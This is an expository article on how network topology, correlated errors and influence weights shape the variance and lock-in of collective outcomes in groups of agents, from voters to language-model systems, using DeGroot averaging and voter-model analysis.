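# Network topology and the variance of collective outcomes in agent systems

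## What topology, outcome variance and lock-in mean

The topology of a network is the pattern of its links. In a group of agents that exchange messages, such as jurors, traders or AI programs, the topology determines which agents hear from which others. Agents that hear one another tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes do not cancel when the group votes, so topology affects the group's reliability. The classical result on group accuracy, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, assumes that voters are independent. If each voter is also more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Many researchers have since studied what happens when voters influence one another.

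### One hundred agents

Suppose n = 100 agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p = 0.7. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the mean score is p. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from that mean. The distance is 1-p with probability p, and p with probability 1-p, so the variance is p(1-p)² + (1-p)p² = p(1-p). Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

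If the agents answer independently, the variances of their scores add up to np(1-p). The share of agents that is right is the total score divided by n, so its variance is that sum divided by n², which is p(1-p)/n = 0.0021. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 4.6 percentage points. In most runs between 61 and 79 agents are right, and fewer than half are right in about nine runs in a million.

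If the other 99 agents copy the first one, each is still right 70% of the time, so the mean share of correct agents is still 70%. But the share can only be 100% or zero, so its variance is that of a single agent, p(1-p) = 0.21. The standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, and the whole group is wrong in 30% of runs.

The change is in the outcome variance, which is how much the group's final result differs between repeated runs of the same system. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) makes the same comparison for any p and n, then simulates seven agents of unequal ability, the weakest right 50% of the time and the best 69%. A majority vote of independent answers was right 68.1% of the time. The vote's accuracy fell as the agents imitated earlier answers more. When they all copied a randomly chosen first speaker, it was 58.4%, the average of the seven individual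 accuracies, so the vote added nothing.

### What correlation does to the variance

Most real groups lie between these extremes. The pairwise correlation r measures how strongly two agents' scores move together: it is 0 if one agent's success is no guide to the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Any two agents then have covariance r × p(1-p). The variance of the total score contains n individual variances and n(n-1) such covariances, and dividing by n² gives:

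variance of the share right = p(1-p) × [1/n + (1 - 1/n) r]

Setting r to 0 or 1 recovers the two cases above. The bracket also equals r + (1-r)/n. Adding agents shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below p(1-p)r, however large the group is.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) derives the same variance and applies a correction long used in survey sampling to convert it into an effective number of opinions. This is the number of independent, equally weighted opinions that would give the same outcome variance as the real group. It equals n/(1 + (n-1)r) and never exceeds 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

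*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) calculates how much copying produces a given r in an old model from the voting literature. In this model, an opinion leader outside the group has the same accuracy as its members. Each member adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise relies on its own judgment. Two members share a source only when both follow the leader. This happens with probability π², which is also their correlation, r. The table applies this result to agents that are right 70% of the time.

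| How often each agent follows the leader | Correlation r | Standard deviation, 100 agents | Effective number of opinions, 100 agents | Standard deviation, unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 4.6 points | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 6.5 points | 50 | 4.6 points |
| 32% | 0.1 | 15 points | 9 | 14 points |
| 71% | 0.5 | 33 points | 2 | 32 points |
| always | 1 | 46 points | 1 | 46 points |

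The second row is surprising because agents that defer one time in ten would look independent in most spot checks, yet a hundred of them are equivalent to only fifty independent agents.

Mean accuracy and correlation determine the variance but not the rest of the distribution, so the formula cannot determine tail risk, the probability of rare and very bad outcomes such as the whole group being wrong at once. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits this point to the voting theorist Serguei Kaniovski. For example, two very large groups can both have p = 0.7 and r = 0.1 but differ in how often the majority is wrong. In the first group, agents are right 84.5% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 55.5% of the time on the hard half, so the majority is almost always right. In the second, everyone is wrong on about 4% of questions, and each agent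 is right 73% of the time on the others, so the majority is wrong on about one question in 25. A theorem in *Odds Law* covers the general case. As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push the members' accuracy below one half.

Published correlations do not all measure r. The main figures of Bertalanič and Fortuna measure how often two agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimate the correlation between the hidden scores behind agents' votes. They find that it is high even among AI models that never exchange messages, especially when the agents are repeated samples from one model.

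### Disagreement inside a run and differences between runs

Outcome variance is easy to confuse with within-group spread, which is how much agents differ from one another inside a single run. For right-or-wrong answers the two have an exact relation. If a share s of the agents is right in some run, the variance of scores inside that run is s(1-s). Averaged over many runs, s(1-s) equals the mean of s minus the mean of s². The mean of s is p, and the mean of s² is p² plus the outcome variance. Hence:

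outcome variance + average within-group spread = p(1-p)

For the independent agents, the variance is 0.0021 between runs and 0.2079 within runs. For the copying agents, it is 0.21 between runs and zero within runs. As long as average accuracy stays fixed, when disagreement within runs falls, the variance between runs rises by the same amount. Outcome variance is therefore largest when the agents agree perfectly in every run.

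Groups of language models show the pattern. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had 24 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly name an object, choosing from three made-up labels with no reward for any of them. The agents came to agree within each run, but the winning label differed from run to run. Someone who watched only one run would have seen a firm consensus and could not have known that chance had picked the label.

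However, agreement does not prove that outcome variance is high. In a version with two labels, "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among groups of 8 agents, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". This is compatible with the identity above because p, the chance that an agent ends up at "Cat", changed with group size. If every agent ends up at "Cat" in every run, p is 1, so p(1-p) and both kinds of variance are zero. Only repeated runs can show whether groups that reach agreement settle on the same label each time.

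Many experiments report only within-group spread. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 language-model agents discuss contested political questions for ten rounds and scored each agent's stance from -1 to +1. They point out that when the spread reaches zero, polling the whole group is no more informative than polling one agent. The spread reached zero in 21 of 108 group runs, each time with all the agents at the same extreme, either +1 or -1. The experiment is good evidence about spread, but it used only three random seeds for each combination of model, topic and network, so it provides little evidence about outcome variance.

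### Nodes, links and the common network shapes

Each agent is a node, and a link joins two nodes if one can read the other's messages. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Where messages travel only one way, incoming and outgoing links need separate counts, because being read by many agents is very different from reading many agents. The degree distribution is the number of nodes with each degree.

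If the 100 agents form a ring, each is linked to the neighbour on either side, so every degree is 2. In a star, one central agent is linked to the other 99, and each of them is linked only to it. The central agent is a hub, a node with far more links than most others. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other, which takes 4,950 links. In a random network, each pair is linked independently with the same probability. If that probability is 6%, the average degree is about 6, and nodes with more than a dozen or so links are rare.

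In heavy-tailed networks, most nodes have few links and a very few hubs have an enormous number. These networks can form when new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Often the degrees roughly follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree k falls in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power. If that power is -3, nodes with twice the degree are one-eighth as common, a decline slow enough that very large hubs still occur. Researchers also call these networks scale-free.

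The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, 100 and 99, and so almost the same average degree. If each agent in the ring copies its left-hand neighbour's original answer once, every answer moves one position around the ring. The share of correct answers does not change, and its standard deviation stays at 4.6 percentage points. If each outer agent in the star copies the middle agent once, the standard deviation rises to 46 points. The agents, their accuracy and the copying rule are the same in both networks. The difference comes entirely from the degree distribution, which determines each agent's influence weight, the share of the final group opinion that traces back to that agent's starting opinion.

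Repeated interaction is more complicated, but Braha and de Aguiar found the same ordering when they simulated voters who keep revising their votes after consulting neighbours, under pressure from a few leaders who never change sides. Heavy-tailed networks produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than random networks did, and rings had the opposite effect. They argue that hubs become secondary opinion leaders because voters consult them disproportionately often. Such comparisons isolate the effect of a network's shape only if the networks have the same average degree. Fadel and colleagues found a clear difference between a complete network and a sparser ring with a few long-range shortcuts, but they caution that link density could explain it as easily as shape.

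A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents, now usually programs built on language models, that work on a task by passing messages to one another. The agents are the nodes of the network. *RADAR* (2026) describes each agent as a language model with an assigned role, a state that holds its knowledge and past interactions, and tools such as a web search or a code compiler. The links are the channels through which one agent's output becomes part of another's input, so *MOC* (2026) treats them as one-way arrows. Software frameworks for building these systems have characteristic shapes. *ST-EVO* (2026) classes MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains, in which each agent hands its work to the next, and AutoGen as a star. *MESA* (2026) distinguishes the links a developer declares, which only make communication possible, from the links that shape the final output when the system runs, so the configuration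 file doesn't fully describe the topology.

### Lock-in and cascades

Correlation can come from a single act of copying, but when agents keep interacting, an early accident may also become permanent. The standard account of how this happens is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989). It considers two technologies, A and B, that each improve as more people adopt them. Customers arrive in random order. Some prefer A and others B, and each also benefits from every previous adopter of the technology they choose. While the two are close, people follow their tastes, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Once A's lead is large enough, the benefit from its previous adopters outweighs even a taste for B, and everybody chooses A from then on. If the early customers had arrived in a different order,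 everybody might have ended up with B.

Such a state is a lock-in. The group will not leave it on its own, or will leave it only after a large push. The strict version occurs when members only copy one another, because once they all give the same answer, there is no other answer to copy. The looser version is probably more common. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) treats lock-ins as long-lived states and derives how long a population takes to switch between them. If that time is longer than the system will run, the difference between the two versions doesn't matter in practice. A lock-in may also form too late to matter. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated Arthur's market with 10,000 adopters and found that after halving the benefit from each previous adopter, the simulation often ended with no lock-in.

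A cascade is a spread in which each adoption makes further adoptions more likely, as in the rush to A in Arthur's market. Cascades and lock-ins often occur together, but a cascade is a process that may stop after a few adoptions, while a lock-in is a state that a group can also reach through slow random drift.

Lock-in raises outcome variance only if the group has at least two states to lock into and chance helps to choose between them. Without lock-in, later events tend to cancel out early luck, and repeated runs move back towards similar results. With lock-in, small events "are not always averaged away", as Arthur put it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The winning state need not be the better one. Arthur's 1989 analysis found that the market could settle on the inferior technology, that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand would not predict which technology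 would win, and that standard taxes or subsidies would not easily displace it.

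## Averaging opinions: how hubs stop errors from cancelling

Agents estimating a number, such as a price, a date or a probability, often move part of the way towards the estimates they hear from one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this behaviour in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears. The model gives exact influence weights for any network, and those weights determine how much of the agents' error remains in the group's final opinion.

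### From starting opinions to a final one

Each agent starts with an opinion and divides one unit of attention among the agents it listens to, which may include itself. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with the average of the opinions it hears, weighted by the attention it pays to each source. These weights never change. If T is the matrix whose entry Tij is the attention agent i pays to agent j, and p(t) is the vector of opinions after t rounds, then p(t) = T p(t-1).

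Suppose the central agent in a star network starts at 80 and the 100 outer agents start at various numbers that average 50. If no agent gives any weight to its own opinion, the central agent moves to 50 in the first round and every outer agent moves to 80. They swap values in every later round, forever. If each agent instead gives half the weight to its own current opinion, the central agent moves to 65 in the first round, halfway between 80 and 50, and so does the average of the outer agents. That average then stays at 65 while the differences among the outer agents halve in every round, so all the agents converge to 65.

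Golub and Jackson (2007) give the general condition in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. If a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other, opinions converge from any starting point unless the lengths of all the loops share a common factor greater than 1. In a star without self-attention, every loop has an even length, so the hub and the other agents keep swapping opinions. If even one agent gives some attention to itself, it creates a loop of length 1, and opinions converge.

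When opinions do converge, they converge to one number:

final opinion = s1 × p1 + s2 × p2 + … + sn × pn

Here p1 is agent 1's starting opinion and s1 is its influence weight, and the weights add up to 1. The group reaches the same final opinion whether it starts from the opinions held before the first round or those held after it, and this determines the weights. Agent j's weight must equal the total attention it receives, with each listener's attention multiplied by that listener's own weight.

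Attention from influential agents therefore counts for more. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, agent 1 listens equally to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Agent 2 receives one and a half units of attention and agent 1 receives one, yet both have an influence weight of 2/5. Agent 1 gets all of agent 2's attention, while agent 2 gets half of agent 1's and all of the attention of agent 3, whose weight is only 1/5.

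### How many opinions a network is worth

Suppose each starting opinion is the truth plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Multiplying an error by s multiplies its variance by s², and the variances of independent errors add up, so:

outcome variance = σ² × (s1² + s2² + … + sn²)

If all the weights are 1/n, this is σ²/n, the usual variance of an average. The effective number of opinions is therefore 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. Correlated answers lower this number, as the committee examples showed, and unequal weights lower it even when every agent starts with an independent opinion.

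The weights are easy to find if links run both ways and each agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours. Influence is then proportional to degree: an agent's weight is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Substituting this into the sum of squares gives:

effective number of opinions = n × (mean degree)² / (mean squared degree)

The same expression governs how long agents take to agree in the voter model, where they copy answers instead of averaging them. Giving weight to their own opinions does not affect the expression, provided every agent gives itself the same share.

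In a ring of 101 agents, every degree is 2, so the square of the mean equals the mean of the squares and the effective number is 101. In a star of 101 agents, the degrees add up to 200, so the central agent has a weight of 1/2 and each of the 100 outer agents has a weight of 1/200. The squared weights add up to 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. The effective number is therefore 3.96, which makes the 101 independent opinions equivalent to about four.

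| Network of 101 agents | Largest influence weight | Effective number of opinions | Standard deviation of the final opinion, if starting errors have one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring | 1% | 101 | 1.0 |
| complete network | 1% | 101 | 1.0 |
| random network, 6% of possible links | about 2% | about 87 | 1.1 |
| star, each agent counts itself as one more neighbour | 34% | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| star, each agent keeps half its attention for itself | 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 |

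The two stars differ because stubbornness increases an agent's influence. An agent's weight is proportional to its degree divided by the share of attention it gives to others. A central agent that counts itself as one neighbour among 101 keeps only 1/101 of its attention for itself, while each outer agent keeps half, so the centre loses some of its advantage.

The star reaches consensus faster than the ring. When each agent gives half its attention to its own opinion, differences among the star's outer agents halve every round, whereas the slowest-fading differences in the ring take about 700 rounds to halve. Golub and Jackson point out that speed and accuracy have no general relation, and an operator who wants a quick consensus could easily choose the less accurate network. An operator using the ring doesn't need to wait for consensus, because polling the agents after any round gives the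 same average opinion.

These results assume that the agents' starting errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the bracket in the variance formula becomes r + (1-r) × (sum of squared weights). With r = 0.1, the ring falls from 101 effective opinions to about 9, and the star from 4 to 3. With r = 0.5, both are worth fewer than two. A better network cannot remove the correlation between starting errors. This limit matters for groups of language models because Li and Hai found high correlations between models that exchange no messages.

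### What happens as the group grows

A star is an extreme case. Real networks more often have a range of hubs, and whether errors still cancel as agents are added depends on the largest influence weight. Golub and Jackson show that the final opinion converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if that weight shrinks to zero. They assume that starting opinions are independent, correct on average and never arbitrarily precise.

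Let m be the largest weight. The sum of squared weights is at least m², because m² is one of its terms, and at most m, because no weight exceeds m and the weights add up to 1. So as the group grows, the sum goes to zero exactly when m does. For a group of fixed size, the same bounds put the effective number of opinions between 1/m and 1/m². An agent with a tenth of the influence therefore limits the group to at most 100 effective opinions, however many others take part.

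With mutual links and equal attention, the condition for errors to cancel is that the largest degree becomes negligible relative to the sum of all degrees as the network grows. In more general networks, Golub and Jackson show that a "prominent" group prevents errors from cancelling completely. Such a group has a fixed size and receives at least some fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through intermediaries. Even a combined 1% of every outsider's attention is enough to make a set of ten agents prominent. But the ceiling in that example is about 100,000 effective opinions, so failing the condition may be harmless to a group of a hundred.

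Nor is meeting it much of a guarantee. Consider a heavy-tailed network in which the share of agents with degree k falls as k to the power -2.5:

- The share of agents with a degree above k falls as k to the power -1.5. The largest of n agents therefore has a degree of about n^(2/3), where only one agent is left above it.
- The mean degree settles at a fixed value as n grows. The mean squared degree does not, because the hubs dominate it. It grows as the square root of the largest degree, which is n^(1/3).
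- The effective number of opinions therefore grows as n / n^(1/3) = n^(2/3).

The largest influence weight is proportional to n^(2/3) / n = n^(-1/3), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the network passes Golub and Jackson's test. But a thousandfold increase in agents yields only a hundredfold increase in effective opinions. This cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 10, compared with 32 in a ring. For any exponent γ between 2 and 3, the effective number of opinions grows as n to the power 2(γ-2)/(γ-1). At γ = 2.2 this is the cube root of n, so a thousandfold increase in agents yields only ten times as many effective opinions.

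### The same problem in an economy

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that supply links between industries can stop independent shocks from cancelling, much as hubs do with errors in averaged opinions. Economists had long doubted that trouble in single industries could cause a recession, because they expected independent shocks to n industries to make total output fluctuate in proportion to 1/√n, which is negligible for a finely divided economy. In the paper's model, the logarithm of national output is a weighted sum of the industries' productivity shocks, and an industry's weight depends on how much other industries buy from it, directly and through their suppliers. The main difference from the DeGroot model is that effects fade along the supply chain, because every industry also uses labour.

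They prove that if the industries' degrees follow a power law, the volatility of output cannot fall faster than a certain power of n. For a degree exponent of 2.5, the bound is n^(-1/3), up to an arbitrarily small change in the power of n. This is the rate derived above for opinions.

Volatility may fall even more slowly, because degrees alone don't determine it when influence runs one way. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two economies with identical degrees. Volatility never disappears in the one where the big suppliers all depend on a single common supplier, but it can in the other, where they don't. The equivalent among agents is an adviser that only the hubs consult, which has a lot of influence despite having few readers.

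By a rough count from their American data for 1972, dividing the economy into 84 industries gives as much diversification as about 52 equally weighted ones, and dividing it into 483 gives as much as about 104. Nearly six times as many industries therefore provided only twice as much diversification. They also extrapolate to an economy of 2,295 industries, each with a volatility of 5.8%. If shocks averaged out at the usual rate, output would fluctuate by about 0.1%. If volatility fell as fast as their estimates allow, output would still fluctuate by 1.8%, close to the observed 2%. This match deserves less weight than the industry counts because the calculation uses a bound as the actual rate, and they call it merely suggestive.

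### Equal variance, unequal tail risk

The effective number of opinions summarises variance, which mostly reflects ordinary runs. In *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) studied what determines the probability of a very bad run, in their case a large economic downturn. If individual shocks follow the normal distribution, the variance is enough to determine this probability, which falls exponentially as the effective number rises. If the shocks have exponential tails, which make extreme values more likely than under the normal distribution, the probability depends instead on the largest single weight.

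This is because a large collective error can arise when many agents err moderately in the same direction or when one influential agent errs enormously. Under the normal distribution, enormous errors are so improbable that the first is the main cause. With fatter tails, the second becomes the main cause, and the effective number no longer reflects the risk of a large collective error.

Two example groups show the size of the effect. In group A, 50 agents have 2% of the influence each. In group B, one agent has 10%, and 81 others share the rest equally. Both groups have an effective number of 50. If individual errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the final opinion is more than 7 too high in about 0.4 runs in a million for both groups. If the errors have the same standard deviation but follow the double-exponential distribution, a common choice with exponential tails, this happens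 in about 1 run in a million for group A and 70 in a million for group B.

In a more extreme case from the 2013 paper, a dominant supplier's weight shrinks only as 1/log n. Exponential-tailed shocks then cause deep recessions about as often as power-law shocks would in an economy with no links. An assessment of tail risk should therefore include the largest influence weight and some evidence on how badly the agent with that weight can fail.

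### Experiments with people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the effect of a hub directly in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of coins in a photograph, and paid them for accuracy. Each participant first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their network neighbours and revised their own. Thirteen groups of 40 worked in an even network where everyone had four neighbours, and thirteen in a star network. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

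The participants behaved roughly as the model assumes. More than 80% of revisions landed between the person's own previous answer and the neighbours' average, or exactly on one of them. (Language models can depart from averaging, for instance by drifting in one direction whatever their peers say.)

In the star networks, the result depended on the central person. Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the initial answers. When the central person's first answer lay on the same side of the group average as the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it lay on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The first case occurred in 30 of 57 group estimates, or about half. Nobody could have picked a good centre from past performance, because accuracy on one type of question was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on another.

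In the even networks, the error of the average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with an improvement in 12 of the 13 groups, while the control groups barely changed. The simple DeGroot model predicts no change, since equal weights leave the average where it was. Stubbornness again seems to explain the improvement. People with more accurate first answers revised them less, so their opinions gained influence even though everyone had the same number of neighbours.

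The evidence for that improvement looks weaker than the evidence for the hub's effect. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021) later reported a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half the groups exchanged only numbers and half talked in a chat room. Exchanging numbers improved the group average in 45% of trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The accurate people are not always the stubborn ones, and when they aren't, exchanging estimates can make the group average less accurate.

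Everyone in the chat rooms could read everyone else's messages, so the communication network had no hub, but some people talked far more than others. Discussion was significantly more likely to improve the group's average when the most talkative person's first answer was on the same side of that average as the truth. Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones. A network in which everyone is equally connected may therefore still have a hub in practice, although a direct test of whether more unequal participation strengthened the effect was too small to be conclusive.

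### When a hub helps

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) identifies centralisation, or inequality in how central members are, as the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, argue that the network cannot be judged without considering the starting estimates. Golub and Jackson assume that these are correct on average, but people's estimates of large quantities often are not. Most are low, and a few are so high that they raise the simple average considerably. A randomly chosen person's estimate is usually below that average, so giving one person extra influence will often bring the group's estimate closer to the truth.

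Suppose the truth is 100 and the agents' estimates follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a median of 100 and a mean of 165. About two-thirds of the estimates fall between 37 and 272. A ring of 101 agents will settle near 165. In the star whose central agent has an influence weight of one half, the final opinion is halfway between that agent's estimate and the average of the others. This opinion is closer to the truth than the ring's in roughly two-thirds of runs.

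Almaatouq and colleagues found support for this in data from four earlier experiments, with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates. Interaction tended to reduce a group's error when the initial answers fitted a skewed distribution better than a normal one, and to increase it otherwise. However, the study compared groups that interacted with groups that didn't, on the assumption that any interaction makes influence less equal, and did not compare star networks with even ones.

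The 2021 experiment is a cleaner test of the statistical idea, though not of the network. Discussion improved the average in 69% of trials when most people's first answers were on the same side of the average as the truth, and in 40% when most were on the other side. The corresponding figures in the older data were 66% and 36%.

Hubs can therefore make a group more accurate in most runs, but they do not make it safer. If the central agent is chosen at random, the final opinion has the same mean in any network, so the bias of the starting estimates remains, and unequal weights can only add variance. In the example above, the root-mean-square error is about 68 for the ring and 126 for the star. The star is usually moderately more accurate, but it is occasionally far less accurate because the central agent holds an extreme estimate. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measure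 how often the centralised group is closer to the truth, whereas expected squared error is the relevant measure for anyone worried about tail risk. A better remedy for skewed estimates is to take their median, which discounts extreme answers without making the result depend on one agent.

### Discounting popular agents

Even if the network is fixed, agents could weight each neighbour in inverse proportion to its degree, so that an agent with 50 links gets a tenth of the weight of an agent with five. With mutual links, an agent's influence is then proportional to the average of 1/degree among its neighbours and does not depend directly on its own degree. If hubs and ordinary agents have similar kinds of neighbours, influence becomes roughly equal, and the effective number of opinions rises back to nearly the number of agents.

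If agents do the opposite and trust each neighbour in proportion to its degree (its number of links), an agent's influence grows roughly as the square of its own degree. A hub with ten times the links of an ordinary agent then has about a hundred times the influence.

Inverse weighting fails in the star. Each outer agent has only one neighbour, so it can't shift attention to anyone else, and the central agent keeps its half of the influence. To reduce that share, the outer agents have to give some attention to their own opinions. The Metropolis weights rule, which engineers use to average measurements across sensor networks, makes them do this. Two linked agents give each other the same attention, 1/(1 + the larger of their two degrees), and each keeps the rest for itself. Because attention is equal in both directions, all agents in a connected network end up with the same influence weight.

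In the star of 101 agents, each outer agent now gives the centre's opinion a weight of 1/101 and its own a weight of 100/101. The effective number rises from 4 to 101, but differences among the outer agents take about 70 rounds to halve instead of one. The agents also need to know one another's degrees and to stick to the rule when a popular neighbour is persuasive. The chat-room results suggest that people would find it hard to stick to the rule.

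### From an average to a decision

When agents in a star average their opinions, the outcomes vary widely between runs but do not form two clusters. If the errors are normally distributed, the final opinion follows a single bell curve centered on the truth, so small errors are still more common than large ones, though the curve is about five times wider than the ring's. Outcomes become all-or-nothing only when the group converts its final opinion into a yes or no.

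Suppose the right decision is yes if some quantity exceeds 50, and its true value is 55.2. Agents whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 are then right 70% of the time on their own, like the hundred agents at the start. After averaging, everyone holds the same opinion and so gives the same answer. That answer is wrong in fewer than one in ten million runs in the ring, but in the star all 101 agents are wrong together in about 15% of runs.

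Averaging halves the 30% failure rate of agents that copy the centre, because it gives the outer agents' opinions some influence. An operator who records the final opinion can also tell a marginal decision, such as 49, from a firm one, such as 30. This information is lost once the agents report only yes or no.

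## Copying a neighbour: the voter model

When the answer is a yes or no, a name or a label, agents cannot average their opinions and can only keep their answer or replace it. The voter model is the simplest model of such a group. At each step, an agent picked at random adopts the current answer of a randomly chosen neighbour. The rule does not use evidence, so the agent copies the answer whether it is right or wrong. In a group of n agents, n steps make up a round, so each agent updates once per round on average. Clifford and Sudbury introduced the model in 1973, and Holley and Liggett did so independently in 1975.

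### Why the group ends unanimous

A network is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of agents. On any finite connected network, the voter model ends in unanimity. From any mixed state of n agents, a lucky run of n-1 steps can spread one agent's answer to everyone, as its neighbours copy it, their neighbours copy them, and so on. The chance of such a run is tiny, but it never falls below some fixed positive number, and there is no limit on the number of attempts. Once reached, unanimity is a lock-in in the strict sense.

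Tracing answers backwards shows where the winning answer comes from. If agent A copied its answer from B, and B had copied it from C, the path runs from A to B to C. Two agents' paths merge when they reach the same agent at the same time, because their earlier history is then identical. Once all the paths have merged, every agent's answer is a copy of one agent's starting answer. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2025) uses this link between merging paths and agreement to study how long agreement takes.

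### Whose answer wins

Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, found each agent's chance of winning from a quantity that stays constant on average. Call the two answers 1 and 0, and let ω be the share of all degrees that belongs to agents with answer 1:

ω = (sum of the degrees of agents with answer 1) / (sum of all degrees)

Suppose agent x has degree kx and answer 1, and its neighbour y has degree ky and answer 0.

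- Agent x copies y with probability 1/n × 1/kx, because the step must pick x and x must then pick y. This would lower the top line of the fraction by kx, so the expected loss is 1/n.
- Agent y copies x with probability 1/n × 1/ky, which would raise the top line by ky. The expected gain is also 1/n.

The two cancel on every link, so the expected value of ω never changes. When the group becomes unanimous, ω is either 1 or 0. The exit probability, the chance that the group ends unanimous at 1, therefore equals the starting value of ω.

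An agent's starting answer therefore wins with probability proportional to the agent's degree. This probability equals the agent's influence weight in the DeGroot model when agents divide their attention equally. But a DeGroot group settles on the weighted average of all the starting opinions, while a voter-model group settles on one of them, chosen with probabilities equal to the weights. Stubbornness raises an agent's chance of winning here too. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, shows that in a group where everyone hears everyone, an agent that switches a tenth as readily as the others has ten times their weight.

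In a star of 101 agents, suppose the hub starts with answer 1 and the 100 outer agents start with answer 0. The hub has half of the total degree, so the group ends unanimous at 1 with probability 1/2. Until the hub first updates, every outer agent that updates copies its 1, and on average half of the outer agents have switched by then. The hub then copies a random outer agent, so it keeps answer 1 with probability 1/2. In a ring of 101 agents, if only one agent starts with answer 1, the group ends unanimous at 1 with probability 1/101.

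A small committee can have the same power as a single hub. Suppose 3 supervisors read only the 97 workers, and the workers read only the supervisors. The degrees in each group add up to 3 × 97 = 291, so if all the supervisors start with one answer and all the workers with the other, each answer wins half of the time.

### When agents push their answers outward

In the voter model, a randomly picked agent copies the answer of a random neighbour. In the invasion process, the picked agent instead overwrites a random neighbour's answer with its own. Sood and colleagues show that an agent's weight is then proportional to 1/degree. In the star, the hub has a weight of 1/100 and each outer agent has a weight of 1, so an answer held only by the hub wins in about one run in 10,000. The hub sends its answer in only one step in 101 on average, and in all the other steps an outer agent overwrites the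 hub's answer.

| What happens at each step | An agent's chance of winning is | Lone hub wins in a star of 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| a random agent copies a random neighbour (voter model) | proportional to degree | 50% |
| on a random link, either end copies the other | equal for all agents | 1% |
| a random agent overwrites a random neighbour (invasion process) | proportional to 1/degree | 0.01% |

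A diagram of who is linked to whom is therefore not enough to identify the influential agents. A coordinator linked to everyone may decide the outcome if the others read its answer, but have almost no influence if they can overwrite it.

### How long agreement takes

When an agent changes its answer, ω jumps by that agent's influence weight. So ω wanders at random between 0 and 1, and large jumps bring it to one end sooner. Over a round, the squared jumps add up to the sum of the squared influence weights, multiplied by the chance that an update changes an answer. That sum is 1 divided by the effective number of opinions, which reappears in Sood and colleagues' formula for the mean consensus time in rounds:

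consensus time = n × (mean degree)² / (mean squared degree) × [ω ln(1/ω) + (1-ω) ln(1/(1-ω))]

The part before the bracket is the effective number of opinions. The bracket reaches its maximum of 0.69 when ω is 1/2. Hubs lower the effective number, so they speed up lock-in. They do not speed it up in the invasion process, where Sood and colleagues find that the time to lock-in grows in proportion to n on any network with a power-law exponent above 2.

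For a heavy-tailed network with an exponent of 2.5, the formula implies that the voter model's consensus time grows as n to the power 0.67. Sood and Redner (2005), in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, measured powers of 0.67 to 0.68 in simulations. At an exponent of 2.7, they measured 0.77 to 0.79 against a predicted 0.82, and they attribute the gap to the limited size of their networks. Avena and colleagues extended the result to one-way links, where the growth depends on how many agents read each agent. The number of agents that each one reads affects only a constant factor.

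The formula treats neighbours as a random sample of the group, which makes it unreliable for some network shapes. For 101 agents split almost evenly, it gives about 70 rounds in both the complete network and the ring. But if the agents with answer 1 sit side by side in the ring, answers can change only at the two boundaries, and agreement takes about 1,275 rounds. For the star, the formula gives 2.7 rounds, which is too short because 50 outer agents need about 4.5 rounds to each update at least once. Even so, the star settles on an answer within a few rounds, far sooner than the ring.

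### The same risk on every connected network

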